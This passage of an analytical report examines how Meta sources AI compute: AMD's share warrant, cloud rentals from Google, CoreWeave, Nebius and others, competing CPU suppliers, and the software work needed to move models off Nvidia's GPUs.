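But the terms look much more like a discount. Meta earns the shares by buying GPUs, and gets none for engineering work alone. The two companies also agreed to treat the warrant for tax purposes as a "sales discount, allowance, or rebate", and not as something AMD issued in return for services. They may have chosen that wording because it suits their tax position, so it isn't conclusive. The terms for OpenAI are stronger evidence. Timothy Arcuri of UBS pointed out that OpenAI had received seemingly the same deal four months earlier, and both warrants are for 160 million shares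 at one cent each, tied to six gigawatts. If AMD were paying for technical help, it would be a strange coincidence for Meta's help and OpenAI's help to earn exactly the same number of shares.

Some of the secret conditions are technical and may require Meta to do development work before it takes its shares. The work would then be a condition of the discount, but AMD would still give Meta more shares for buying more GPUs.

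The size of the discount at signing is a better guide to AMD's position than the $96 billion, because neither company could count on AMD's shares tripling. At $196 a share, the warrant was worth at most $31 billion, or 31–52 per cent of the reported purchase values, and its actual value was lower because Meta might never meet the conditions. A discount of up to a half is large, but AMD had to compete with Meta's own MTIA chips as well as with Nvidia. Bank of America assumes that Meta's chips cost 40 per cent less than bought ones, so the discount would bring AMD's GPUs close to their price.

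Su said that the MI450 would have done well without the agreement, and Meta had already bought AMD's earlier GPUs without a warrant. AMD seems to have offered the shares to get a much larger order and a second famous customer to show other buyers. It could have offered a lower cash price instead. That would have cost AMD money even if the partnership failed, whereas the warrant costs little unless AMD sells a lot of GPUs and its shares rise. But AMD promised shares rather than an amount of money, so the cost rises with the share price. By November, the shares were worth more than twice Arya's $30 billion.

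### How the incentives differ from Nvidia's

Nvidia and Meta announced no equity component in their agreement. Tom's Hardware contrasts Nvidia with AMD on this point and says that Nvidia's customers "line up anyway". ABI Research notes that Nvidia has taken a stake in the customer in several other deals, whereas AMD offered Meta a stake in AMD.

The warrant gives Meta a reason to keep buying from AMD that is unrelated to chip quality. Under the equal-tranche assumption, a sixth gigawatt could bring Meta $16 billion of shares if AMD's stock were at $600. Nvidia could offer a better GPU at the same price and still lose that order. Meta's announced agreement with Nvidia has no such reward, so Meta can postpone Nvidia purchases without losing shares. It may lose its place in the queue, though, which matters a great deal in a shortage.

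The warrant gives Meta less incentive to buy from AMD when AMD's share price is low. If the share price stayed well below the next threshold, further purchases would earn Meta nothing for the time being, and AMD would have to win them on the price and performance of its chips. This could easily happen in a general fall in AI shares, when Meta would also be most likely to want fewer chips.

As a prospective shareholder, Meta also benefits from helping AMD succeed with other customers. This supports Su's description of the warrant as an "aligned incentive structure", but only while Meta expects to receive shares or chooses to keep them. The warrant also doesn't help Meta pay for the GPUs up front, because Meta can sell shares only after a tranche clears. It has to find the cash before then, at a time when its free cash flow has turned negative.

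### Deliveries by November 2026

AMD has met its announced schedule for the first shipments, which were due to start in the second half of 2026. No part of the warrant had vested by 27 June. In its second-quarter results, AMD named Meta among the companies deploying Helios. In the third quarter, it began large-scale shipments of the MI455X, the MI450-series model used in Helios. According to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, Su told analysts on 3 November that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle had their first racks running.

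Meta's first racks may not be doing much production work yet. Su said that customers were running their latest models on Helios, but *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Meta was testing early systems. Both could be true if the first delivery was small. Su referred only to the MI455X, so it is also unclear whether these racks contain Meta's custom GPU.

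Shipments must still be small. AMD's data-centre revenue, which includes CPUs, rose by $1.8 billion between the second and third quarters. If Helios accounted for all of the increase, at $10 billion per gigawatt, AMD shipped less than a fifth of a gigawatt to all its customers. AMD expects total revenue to rise by another $3.6 billion in the fourth quarter, as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro start shipping the racks. Even if Helios accounts for that increase too, AMD will have shipped about 0.7 gigawatts in 2026. Helios revenue could exceed these increases if sales of older GPUs fell, but Meta's first tranche is very unlikely to vest before 2027.

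The pace after that has to be much faster. An analyst on the November call put AMD's planned deployments for 2027 at roughly three gigawatts, and Su said AMD already knew which data centres the GPUs were going to. If Meta received a third of that capacity and completed its first gigawatt at the end of 2027, it would have a little over three years to buy the other five before the warrant expired. It would need to buy about 1.6 gigawatts a year, more than half of the total planned for all AMD customers in 2027. OpenAI has until October 2030 to earn the same number of shares.

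## Capacity that Meta rents from Google and other clouds

Meta cannot use chips from Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom until it has a data centre with enough power to run them, and a large one takes years to build. A cloud company that already has a site can supply computing sooner. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Meta (2025) told investors that its computing needs had outgrown even the previous quarter's expectations, and that it would meet them "both by building our own infrastructure and contracting with third party cloud providers".

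Meta also leases whole data centres, where it installs its own choice of chips. It took on about $68 billion of these leases in July 2026 alone, according to Arkolith. Under a cloud contract, the provider buys the chips, so Meta's choice of provider can decide whether Nvidia makes the sale.

### What renting costs, and how it looks in the accounts

Suppose Meta can either buy servers that cost $10 billion and last five years or rent the same capacity from a cloud company for $2.5 billion a year. Both prices exclude power and buildings.

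| | Meta buys | Meta rents |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure in the first year | $10 billion | None |
| Expense in each year | $2 billion of depreciation | $2.5 billion of rent |
| Effect on free cash flow in the first year | −$10 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| Effect on free cash flow over five years | −$10 billion | −$12.5 billion |

Renting costs more in total because the provider has to pay interest and make a profit. But it takes $7.5 billion less cash in the first year, which matters to Meta because its free cash flow has turned negative.

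Part of the rent that Meta pays cloud companies could appear in its forecast for capital expenditure. Under American accounting rules, a contract that gives the customer control of particular machines counts as a lease, and some of the capacity that cloud companies dedicate to Meta may fall under that rule. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) notes that the forecast includes principal payments on finance leases.

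Until a rental starts, it appears only in a note to Meta's accounts. Meta had $454.52 billion of non-cancelable commitments at the end of September, nearly double the March figure, according to Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026). InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026) adds $355.7 billion of leases that had not begun and up to $14.7 billion of conditional cloud purchases, for a total of about $825 billion. Meta's long-term debt was about a tenth of that total, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). The same article puts the amount due in 2027 at $121.4 billion, up from $81.7 billion three months earlier.

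For the extra cost of renting, Meta gets time. Say the computing earns *V* a year, owning it costs *C* a year and renting it costs *R*. Meta can rent now for *T* years or wait *d* years for its own site. Over those *T* years, renting leaves Meta better off if

*d* (*V* − *C*) > *T* (*R* − *C*)

The left side is the profit Meta would lose by waiting, and the right side is the extra it pays over the whole contract. Given the figures in the table, renting on a five-year contract to avoid a two-year wait is worthwhile only if the computing earns more than $3.25 billion a year. If Meta could rent for just the two years until its own site was ready, the threshold would be $2.5 billion. Long contracts therefore make renting worthwhile only for quite valuable work, and nearly all of Meta's known contracts last five years or more.

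### Meta's contracts with Google

In August 2025, Google and Meta agreed to a six-year cloud contract worth more than $10 billion. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*, attributes those figures to Reuters. We can't tell from them which chips Meta would use. Google rents out Nvidia's GPUs as well as its own TPUs because cloud customers still expect Nvidia's chips, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*.

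In November 2025, The Information reported that Meta was discussing with Google renting TPUs from Google Cloud in 2026 and putting TPUs in Meta's own data centres from 2027.

On 26 February 2026, nine days after the Nvidia announcement, The Information reported that Meta had signed a multiyear contract, worth billions of dollars, to rent Google's TPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026) cites The Information's anonymous sources as saying that Meta would use the TPUs to train and run its next large language models. The two companies were also discussing a purchase of millions of TPUs but had not reached an agreement.

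Faisal writes that Bloomberg reported in April that Meta had signed a multibillion-dollar TPU rental that month. This sounds like the same contract at a later stage, though it could be a second one. Meta disclosed that the infrastructure contracts it signed in April added about $24 billion to its non-cancelable commitments. If the TPU rental was among them, its non-cancelable part was worth less than $24 billion, because Meta also contracted for Amazon's CPUs in April.

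Google has since confirmed that Meta uses the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, published on 22 October, describes a post on Google's developer blog saying that TPUs now serve AI in production at Meta. Meta uses a new version of SGLang, a program for running finished models, that works directly with PyTorch, the software framework that Meta created and most AI developers use to write their models. Meta can now move most models to TPUs without rewriting much code, because SGLang no longer needs Google's own framework, JAX, to run on them.

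That confirms that Meta uses TPUs for inference, but not that it trains models on them. Meta trained its Muse models on Nvidia's GPUs at Prometheus, and neither Meta nor Google has publicly identified a major Meta model trained on TPUs. Meta may well use them for experiments or smaller models.

The hardware is certainly capable of training. Google can join up to 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs into one system, called a pod, with 1.77 petabytes of HBM, or 192 gigabytes per chip. SiliconANGLE repeats Google's claim that Ironwood has more than 118 times the 8-bit computing rate of its nearest competitor, which is almost certainly a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. A pod has 128 times as many chips as that rack, so each TPU is slightly slower than each GPU. The pod helps with training because it puts so many chips on one fast network.

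The talks about buying TPUs for 2027 don't appear to have produced a contract, and Meta's latest negotiations are for more rentals. The Tom's Hardware headline puts the chips in Meta's own data centres, but a TPU that Meta rents in Google's building also serves AI "in production at Meta".

Bloomberg reported on 2 December that Meta was close to leasing 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a cloud company set up by the investment firm Blackstone and Google's parent, Alphabet. IT之家's *消息称Meta接近达成数百亿美元协议，拟从Crux AI租赁谷歌TPU* (2026) gives a five-year term and a value in the tens of billions of dollars. Meta was also close to a separate contract for computing from Google Cloud, possibly of similar value. The terms of both deals could still change.

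"Tens of billions" means at least $20 billion, or $53 billion per gigawatt for 375 megawatts. This falls within Jensen Huang's range of $50–60 billion for a gigawatt of AI data centre. So even at $20 billion, Meta would pay roughly the price of a new data centre of the same capacity over five years and own nothing at the end, although the rent should also cover most running costs.

The actual figure is probably higher. Crux launched with $5 billion from Blackstone and has asked banks to raise its loan from $22 billion to $29 billion. If it spent the combined $34 billion on the 500 megawatts it plans to rent out in 2027, Meta's three-quarters of that capacity would cost Crux $25.5 billion before interest and electricity. Crux could charge less than that only if part of the loan were for later sites, or if it expected to earn a lot from the chips after Meta's lease ended.

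### CoreWeave, Nebius, Oracle and Crusoe

CoreWeave and Nebius, the specialist AI clouds, have both disclosed what Meta has agreed to pay.

| Provider | Signed or announced | Value | Term | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | August 2025 | Over $10 billion (reported) | Six years | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave | September 2025 | Up to $14.2 billion | To December 2031 | Nvidia GB300 |
| Oracle | By October 2025 | About $20 billion (reported) | Several years | Not disclosed |
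| Nebius | November 2025 | About $3 billion | Five years | GPUs |
| Google Cloud | February or April 2026 | Billions (reported) | Several years | TPUs |
| Nebius | March 2026 | $12 billion, plus up to $15 billion if Nebius cannot sell the capacity | Five years | Nvidia Vera Rubin for the $12 billion |
| CoreWeave | March 2026 | About $21 billion | To December 2032 | Some Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| Crusoe | June 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
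| Crux AI | Not yet signed | Tens of billions (reported) | Five years | TPUs |
| Google Cloud | Not yet signed | Possibly tens of billions (reported) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Meta has rented capacity from CoreWeave since at least December 2023, when the two signed a master agreement. Each later order sets the quantity, price and dates. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave signs $14.2B cloud capacity agreement with Meta* describes the September 2025 order, which gave Meta an option to add capacity into 2032. Briefing.com's *CoreWeave soars as company lands blockbuster $14.2 bln deal with Meta Platforms* (2025) covers the chips.

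Meta evidently wanted more capacity within six months. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the $21 billion order of 31 March covers new capacity and the use of an option from an earlier order, so it is in addition to the $14.2 billion. CoreWeave (2026) announced that the capacity would be spread across several sites and that Meta would use it to expand inference, which Meta also intends to run on AMD's MI450 and its own MTIA 450.

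The first Nebius contract appears in a notice by Nebius's law firm, Morgan Lewis (2025). Under the second, which Nebius (2026) announced on 16 March, Nebius will dedicate $12 billion of Vera Rubin capacity to Meta from early 2027. In return for access to those systems, Meta promised to buy up to $15 billion of capacity in other Nebius data centres. Nebius intends to sell that capacity to other customers, and Meta has to buy only what remains unsold.

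Meta is thus protecting Nebius against the risk of unsold capacity, apparently partly in exchange for getting Rubin GPUs early. This promise almost certainly explains the conditional cloud purchases in Meta's accounts, which shrink if the provider finds other buyers. They stood at $14.72 billion at the end of March and were still about $14.7 billion at the end of September, so Nebius had probably not sold much of the capacity to anyone else by then, perhaps because it hadn't finished building it.

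Oracle confirmed in October 2025 that it had a cloud contract with Meta. In September, while the companies were still negotiating, Bloomberg had valued the deal at about $20 billion.

Meta's deals with Crusoe may be larger than any of these. *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that they cover about 1.6 gigawatts at sites in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri. At Huang's price, building and equipping that much capacity would cost $80–96 billion. But Crusoe develops data centres as well as running them, and Meta might install its own chips there, which would make the deals closer to leases of buildings.

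### How much of the rent reaches Nvidia

To fill an order from Meta, CoreWeave or Nebius has to buy GPUs from Nvidia. If Meta instead rents a TPU for a job that a GPU could have done, Google makes the chip and Nvidia makes no sale, although the two kinds of contract look alike in Meta's accounts.

| Chips | Signed | Close to signing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | About $50 billion, plus up to $15 billion conditional | None reported |
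| TPUs | Billions, exact value not disclosed | At least $20 billion |
| Not disclosed | About $30 billion from Google and Oracle, plus Crusoe | Possibly $20 billion or more from Google Cloud |

Among signed contracts where the type of chip is known, Nvidia chips are probably well ahead of TPUs. The Crux lease would narrow the gap considerably. If the new Google Cloud contract is also for TPUs, the two could end up close to equal.

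Nvidia receives only part of the $50 billion. Bank of America assumes that chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, which would give Nvidia at most $30 billion. Nvidia's actual share must be lower, because the rent also covers electricity, interest and the provider's profit.

Some of these sales also replace purchases that Meta would otherwise have made for its own buildings. But Meta has been short of finished, powered sites, and Faisal reports that construction delays across the United States are driving business to companies like CoreWeave. Because Meta can use other companies' buildings, Nvidia probably sells more GPUs, or at least sells them earlier.

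How much Nvidia loses from Meta's TPU rentals is uncertain for a similar reason. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell the GPUs that Meta doesn't buy to other customers. Meta's use of TPUs would start to reduce Nvidia's sales once supply caught up with demand, and by then Meta's software would already be running on TPUs.

Rented GPUs may count towards the "millions" in the February agreement, but the disclosed contracts can't account for a large share of them. At $53 billion per gigawatt, the lowest price consistent with the reports about Crux, $50 billion would rent a little under one gigawatt, enough for roughly 300,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's GPUs, depending on the generation. If cloud partners house a million or more, Meta must have larger contracts that neither side has published. Those contracts could be among Meta's non-cancelable commitments, since the known CoreWeave and Nebius contracts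 make up only about a ninth of the total.

Nvidia also supports these providers financially. The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius five days before the Meta contract. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* explains that Nvidia has agreed to pay for CoreWeave capacity that other customers don't take, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion that runs to April 2032. Meta's promise to Nebius is similar, and both commitments make it easier for a specialist cloud to borrow money and buy more of Nvidia's GPUs.

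### A competitor's chips, long contracts and borrowed money

Google competes with Meta for advertising, and its Gemini models compete with Meta's Muse. While TPUs are scarce, Google has to divide them between its own products and customers such as Meta. A signed contract protects Meta until it expires, but Google doesn't have to renew it or offer Meta its newest chips. Crux reduces Meta's dependence on Google only slightly, because Alphabet owns part of Crux and Google supplies its TPUs.

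Meta can tolerate this risk for now. The 375 megawatts from Crux would be less than 3 per cent of the 14 gigawatts that Meta reportedly plans to have in 2027, and Meta could move inference to other chips if Google became difficult to deal with. It would be more exposed if it trained its main models on TPUs, since it would need a very large number of them in one place. Buying TPUs outright would reduce the risk, because Google couldn't take back machines in Meta's own buildings, but Meta would still need Google for software updates and new chips.

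Meta can't easily leave a rental before the contract ends. Either side can end the CoreWeave agreement "for cause", which normally means a serious breach by the other, and a better chip elsewhere would not qualify. The September 2025 order commits Meta to GB300 systems until the end of 2031. Nvidia's Rubin already reads its memory nearly three times as fast as the Blackwell GPUs in those systems, and several more generations should arrive before 2032. Meta therefore runs much the same risk of being left with old chips as if it had bought them.

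Renting cloud capacity does avoid a long commitment to a building. Meta's data-centre leases run for up to 30 years, and BTW Media warns that a site chosen years ahead may not suit the power, cooling and network needs of later servers. With a five-year cloud rental, the provider has to solve that problem.

The providers buy chips with borrowed money and repay it from their customers' rent. Crux's loan would be almost six times the $5 billion that Blackstone put in. A provider in financial trouble wouldn't necessarily cut Meta off, because its lenders would want the rent to keep coming in. It would be worse for Meta if a provider couldn't borrow enough to finish a site. Meta would keep most of its money, since its payments to CoreWeave depend on delivery and working service, but it would have to find the capacity somewhere else. CoreWeave has already sold most of its capacity through 2027,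 and Nebius expects to add only about a gigawatt a year for all its customers.

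## Competition to supply Meta's central processors

Meta rents CPUs as well as accelerators. In April 2026 it agreed to rent tens of millions of processor cores in Amazon's cloud, and between February and June it made CPU agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Arm and Qualcomm. CPUs used to get little attention in AI because one CPU could serve several accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'* reports a shift from as many as eight GPUs per CPU towards one GPU per CPU in some cases, mainly because of AI agents.

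### Why agents use so much CPU time

An agent is a language model that can use software tools. When someone asks an agent to plan a trip, for example, the model, running on an accelerator, first writes a request for a web search. A CPU sends the request, downloads the pages and extracts the text for the model to read. The model may then write a short program to compare prices. A CPU runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage anything else, and returns the result. Another program, also on a CPU, tracks the steps and starts the next one. This cycle may repeat dozens of times before the user gets an answer.

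Training agents also requires CPUs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that worked. According to Nvidia, the CPU's jobs in this process include running code and evaluating results. If the model is learning to program, CPUs have to run and test the code from every attempt.

Faster accelerators make CPU speed more important. If a task spends 60 seconds running the model and 20 seconds running tools, an accelerator three times as fast cuts the total from 80 seconds to 40, and the tools then take half of it. The accelerator can serve other users while a tool runs, but it has to keep the waiting conversation in memory or load it again afterwards, so a slow CPU can tie up expensive HBM.

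Companies that sell CPUs have an incentive to exaggerate this demand. Amazon includes "real-time reasoning" in its list of CPU-intensive work, although the model's own reasoning runs mostly on accelerators. Nvidia estimates the market for its CPUs at $200 billion, while most of the industry expects a total market of around $120 billion by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Morgan Stanley estimated in April that agents could add as much as $60 billion. Most data-centre work is still of the older kind, and Tom's Hardware expects it to stay that way for several years.

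### Grace and Vera without GPUs

Nvidia designed its Grace CPU mainly to supply data to its GPUs. xpu.pub's *Adopting Grace, Meta is Nvidia’s First Major Server-Processor Customer* describes Grace as moving data between its own large memory and the GPU's smaller one. In February 2026, alongside the order for GPUs, Meta agreed to use Grace in servers without GPUs.

A single Grace CPU has 72 cores, each able to run a program independently, and up to 480 gigabytes of low-power LPDDR memory. Nvidia also sells two joined together, with 144 cores. *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production*, from Tom's Hardware, gives these specifications and reports that Meta is getting up to twice the performance per watt on certain workloads.

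Nvidia executive Ian Buck gave that figure in an interview with The Register. The Decoder quotes him as saying that Grace can deliver it on "back end workloads", such as databases. Electronic Design's *NVIDIA to Supply Millions of GPUs and CPUs to Meta* attributes to Meta only the vaguer claim of significant improvements. None of these reports names the chip that Grace was compared with. If that chip was in servers several years old, any new CPU would have shown some of the same gain.

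Nvidia has separately compared Grace with AMD's Turin, the generation before Venice. Grace was up to three times better in Nvidia's tests on data analysis and scientific computing. Nvidia at least named a recent competitor in this comparison, but it also chose the tests, and they don't show how Grace performs on Meta's software.

Electronic Design attributes Grace's efficiency to its Arm architecture. Its low-power memory probably matters as well, because databases spend much of their time moving data. If the architecture alone explained the efficiency, Meta could get the same benefit from other Arm chips.

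Doubling performance per watt would be valuable to a company short of power. If Meta moved work that uses 100 megawatts to CPUs that are twice as efficient, it would free 50 megawatts. That could power and cool about 350 Blackwell racks, which hold about 25,000 GPUs. But the improvement is "up to" twofold, so most of the work would gain less.

Neither company has said how many Grace CPUs Meta will install. Buck said in the summer that Nvidia had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of standalone Grace servers across all its customers. Meta could account for a large share of those, since Nvidia called Meta's deployment the first large-scale one. But Meta is very unlikely to have received millions, which casts further doubt on SiliconANGLE's report that it was buying about as many CPUs as GPUs.

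Vera, Grace's successor, is a more serious competitor for general server work. It has 88 cores of Nvidia's own design and up to 1.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, or about 14 gigabytes a second per core, compared with about 7 for the double Grace. Nvidia puts all the cores on one piece of silicon and uses much of the area for the connections between them. AMD and Intel build their server CPUs from chiplets, which allows more cores but slows communication between them. Vera should therefore suit data-heavy jobs and agents that need quick results, while a buyer who wants the most cores for the money may do better elsewhere.

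Nvidia sells Vera in racks of up to 256 CPUs. A Vera Rubin rack has 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs, so it would need another 36 CPUs to reach the one-to-one ratio that some agent work requires. One full CPU rack could supply the extra CPUs for about seven GPU racks. If much of Meta's work came to need that ratio, Nvidia could sell Meta nearly as many standalone CPUs as it sells Meta inside GPU racks.

Nvidia had described large-scale use of Vera at Meta in 2027 only as a possibility. On 27 October 2026, when Nvidia also agreed to buy $3 billion of Meta's shares, Meta said it planned to broaden its use of Vera. But Deutscher (2026) points out in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* that companies often install Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs together. Meta may have meant the CPUs that come with its GPUs, so a large standalone order is still uncertain.

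### The other CPU suppliers

AMD announced its own CPU agreement with Meta on 24 February, a week after Nvidia, and three more suppliers had done the same by the end of June.

| Supplier and CPU | Announced | Quantity | Availability | Buy or rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Grace, standalone | 17 February 2026 | Not disclosed | In use | Buy |
| Nvidia Vera, standalone | 17 February 2026 | Not disclosed | Possible in 2027 | Buy |
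| AMD Venice and Verano | 24 February 2026 | Not disclosed | Venice from late 2026, Verano in development | Buy |
| Arm AGI CPU | 24 March 2026 | Not disclosed | Server systems on show by October 2026 | Buy |
| Amazon Graviton | April 2026 | Tens of millions of cores to start | Not disclosed | Rent |
| Qualcomm Dragonfly C1000 | 24 June 2026 | Not disclosed | Production from late 2028 | Buy |

AMD started from the strongest position because Meta had already installed millions of AMD's EPYC server CPUs over several generations. Under its February agreement with AMD, Meta became a lead customer for the next two generations, Venice and Verano. AMD says it designed Verano to deliver more performance per dollar and per watt on particular workloads.

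Meta would need at least about 75,000 Venice CPUs for the first gigawatt of AMD's Helios GPU racks, which have one CPU for every four GPUs and would hold about 300,000 GPUs in total. Any large growth in AMD's CPU business at Meta would therefore have to come from ordinary servers.

Dina (2026) reports in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* that AMD's CPUs also support the computing behind Meta's newest product, a personal agent called Muse. Nvidia designed Vera for agents, but Meta already had an agent running on a competitor's CPUs before Vera was available in quantity.

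Arm used to make its money by licensing CPU designs to other companies, including Nvidia and Amazon. The AGI CPU is the first chip it sells itself. Meta helped develop it, is the lead customer and plans several more generations with Arm (Meta, 2026). Meta wants to use it for its apps and alongside MTIA, whose servers also need CPUs. Arm also sells the chip to other companies.

Arm (2026) claims more than twice the performance per rack of x86 systems, which use the kind of CPU that Intel and AMD make. That doesn't necessarily mean twice the performance per watt, because a rack can do more work by holding more chips, and it may then draw more power. At an industry conference in October, Arm and its partners showed designs holding 128 or 336 of the CPUs in a rack, as well as work on Meta's Yosemite rack design (Arm, 2026). None of this establishes how many of these CPUs Meta has installed.

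Amazon's agreement is the only one with a published quantity, but counting cores makes it sound larger than it is. Graviton5, the latest version, has 192 cores, so 20 million cores would be about 104,000 chips and 50 million would be about 260,000. Even 260,000 is far fewer than the millions of CPUs Meta has bought from AMD over the years.

It is still a lot of capacity for agents. If each running agent needs two cores, 20 million cores could run ten million agents at once. That is about one agent for every Muse user in the United States and Canada in October, and most of those users would not have been using Muse at the same moment. Meta must expect rapid growth or have other uses for the cores, and Amazon does mention "various workloads".

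Amazon describes the processors as part of its cloud service, though neither company calls the agreement a rental. Amazon offers Meta direct access to the machines, on which Meta can run its own virtual machines. This makes the work easier to move elsewhere. Amazon did not disclose the price or the length of the contract. Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, called diversifying the company's sources of computing "a strategic imperative".

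Qualcomm will supply CPUs for Meta's next generation of servers, starting in the second half of 2028 at the earliest (Qualcomm, 2026). That is too late to relieve a shortage in 2026 or 2027, but it gives Meta another possible supplier when it negotiates for later years.

### Moving software from one CPU to another

Meta can use this many CPU suppliers because the chips share instruction sets. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or reading from memory. Intel's and AMD's server CPUs use the x86 instruction set, while Grace, Vera, Graviton and the AGI CPU use Arm's. A program for one x86 chip will usually run on another without changes, and the same is true among Arm chips if the program avoids optional features that only some of them have.

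Engineers write most software in languages that don't depend on the chip, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the CPU they choose. Linux, the common databases and languages such as Python already run on both x86 and Arm. Accelerators from different suppliers share no common instruction set, and their software needs much more tuning for each design. Meta, for example, spent eight months getting one advertising model to run well on the MTIA 200.

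Moving from x86 to Arm still costs money. Meta has to recompile each service and the libraries it uses, and replace any code that programmers wrote in x86 instructions for speed. Meta may have to wait for a supplier to produce an Arm version of software that it can't recompile itself. While it uses both kinds of CPU, it also has to build and test every update twice.

Some of the faults are hard to find. Programs often have one core write a result and then set a flag to show that it is ready. On x86, another core that reads the new flag will also read the new result. On Arm, it can read the new flag and then the old result unless the programmer has explicitly ruled this out. A program with this mistake may work for years on x86 and then fail occasionally on Arm.

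Whether moving a service from x86 to Arm is worthwhile depends mostly on how many servers run it. Suppose the move takes five engineers a year and costs $2.5 million, each server costs $10,000 a year to own and run, and Arm saves a fifth of this. A service on 1,250 servers would recover the cost in one year, and a service on 50 servers would need 25 years. Meta should therefore move its biggest services first and keep x86 for many small ones. This alone gives AMD a secure share of Meta's CPU purchases for some time.

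Meta was already running Arm software before 2026, on the Grace CPUs in its Blackwell racks. Nvidia and Meta are improving the libraries that CPU programs depend on. According to Electronic Design, the companies expect this to strengthen the software available for Arm CPUs in general. So Nvidia's work to make Grace and Vera attractive to Meta also makes it easier for Meta to use Graviton or the AGI CPU, because most of the expense of adopting Arm comes with the first supplier.

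### How secure Nvidia's new business is

Nvidia's CPU sales to Meta are safest from competition inside Nvidia's own GPU racks, where Grace and Vera CPUs connect directly to the GPUs and Meta can't replace them with Graviton. Two million GPUs in these racks would come with a million CPUs, even if Meta preferred other CPUs. AMD has the same advantage in its Helios racks.

The standalone CPUs are new business for Nvidia, but Meta can replace them much more easily than it can replace accelerators. The shortage of computing probably explains part of Meta's haste to sign other suppliers, and the chips aren't perfect substitutes. Buck said in March that no single CPU model would serve the whole market. But if Nvidia charged too much for Vera, Meta could move at least some of the work to another supplier's CPUs without the long process of adapting a model to a new accelerator.

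Vera may have an advantage in WhatsApp's AI features, because Meta plans to use Nvidia's confidential computing for them. That won't necessarily win Nvidia a large order, since AMD's server CPUs offer similar protection. AMD can't rely on its share warrant to sell CPUs, because Meta earns those shares only by buying GPUs. Nvidia will probably have to win any large standalone Vera order from Meta for 2027 on price, performance and delivery dates.

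## What makes it hard to replace Nvidia

Meta can move most programs from one supplier's CPUs to another's without rewriting much of the code, but accelerators are harder to swap. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, the analyst Zeus Kerravala (2026) argues that Nvidia's defence against competitors has always been the systems, software and supply chain around the chip, rather than the chip itself. Meta is better placed than almost any other customer to overcome the software barrier, because it created PyTorch and owns the code it would have to move. It has much less control over the supply of chips and memory.

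### How one operation reaches the chip

One of Meta's advertising models takes a long history of a user's actions and shortens it with a one-dimensional convolution. The model stores each event in the history as 96 numbers, and the convolution slides a window along the events. If the window covers three events, the convolution multiplies the 288 numbers inside by 288 learned weights and adds the results to get one output number. It does this with 96 different sets of weights at each position. In production, Meta processes 2,048 histories of 200 events at once.

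*KernelEvolve* (2025, revised July 2026), a paper by Meta's engineers, traces this operation on Nvidia's H100. The model's author requests the convolution with one line of PyTorch that is the same for every chip. PyTorch then has to find a kernel, a small program that carries out an operation on a particular kind of accelerator. On an Nvidia GPU, it calls cuDNN, Nvidia's library of kernels for neural networks. cuDNN is part of CUDA, the programming tools and libraries that Nvidia has been building for its GPUs for about twenty years.

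The H100 ran five kernels for that one line. cuDNN's fast convolution needs the numbers in a different order from PyTorch's, so one kernel rearranged the input and another the weights. A third did the convolution as a large matrix multiplication, and a fourth put the output back in the original order. PyTorch's own compiler, Inductor, generated the fifth, which did the final additions. Inductor generates its kernels in Triton, a language for programming accelerators, and Triton's compiler turns them into instructions for the chip.

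Nvidia's cuDNN library supplies the most difficult kernel, and Nvidia's tools produce the final machine code for all the kernels. Meta's other accelerators need replacements for both.

| | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | MTIA | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made kernels | cuDNN and other CUDA libraries | AMD's ROCm libraries | Meta's own | Few, because the compiler generates most |
| Compiler for other operations | Inductor and Triton | Inductor and Triton | Triton with Meta's extensions | XLA |
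| Hand-written kernels | CUDA or Triton | HIP or Triton | MTIA's version of C++, or Triton | Pallas or JAX |

The PyTorch line is the same in every column. If a model uses only standard operations, Meta may need no new code to run it on AMD's GPUs. Kernels written in CUDA take more work, because Meta has to translate them into HIP, AMD's similar language, and then retune them for the different caches on AMD's chips. Triton kernels can run on Nvidia's, AMD's and Meta's chips, but each chip works best with different settings, such as how much data to load at a time. A fast Triton kernel for MTIA may also need special instructions that pass data between neighbouring processing elements.

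Meta has already moved much of this code away from CUDA. It has more than 8,000 Triton kernels, which now outnumber its CUDA kernels, and the number of CUDA kernels has stopped growing. Staying with Nvidia also takes work. The H100 added ways of moving data and dividing up the arithmetic that the A100 lacked, and engineers had to restructure their kernels to use them. Leaving Nvidia therefore adds less work than a full rewrite, because Meta would have to adapt its kernels to Nvidia's next chip anyway.

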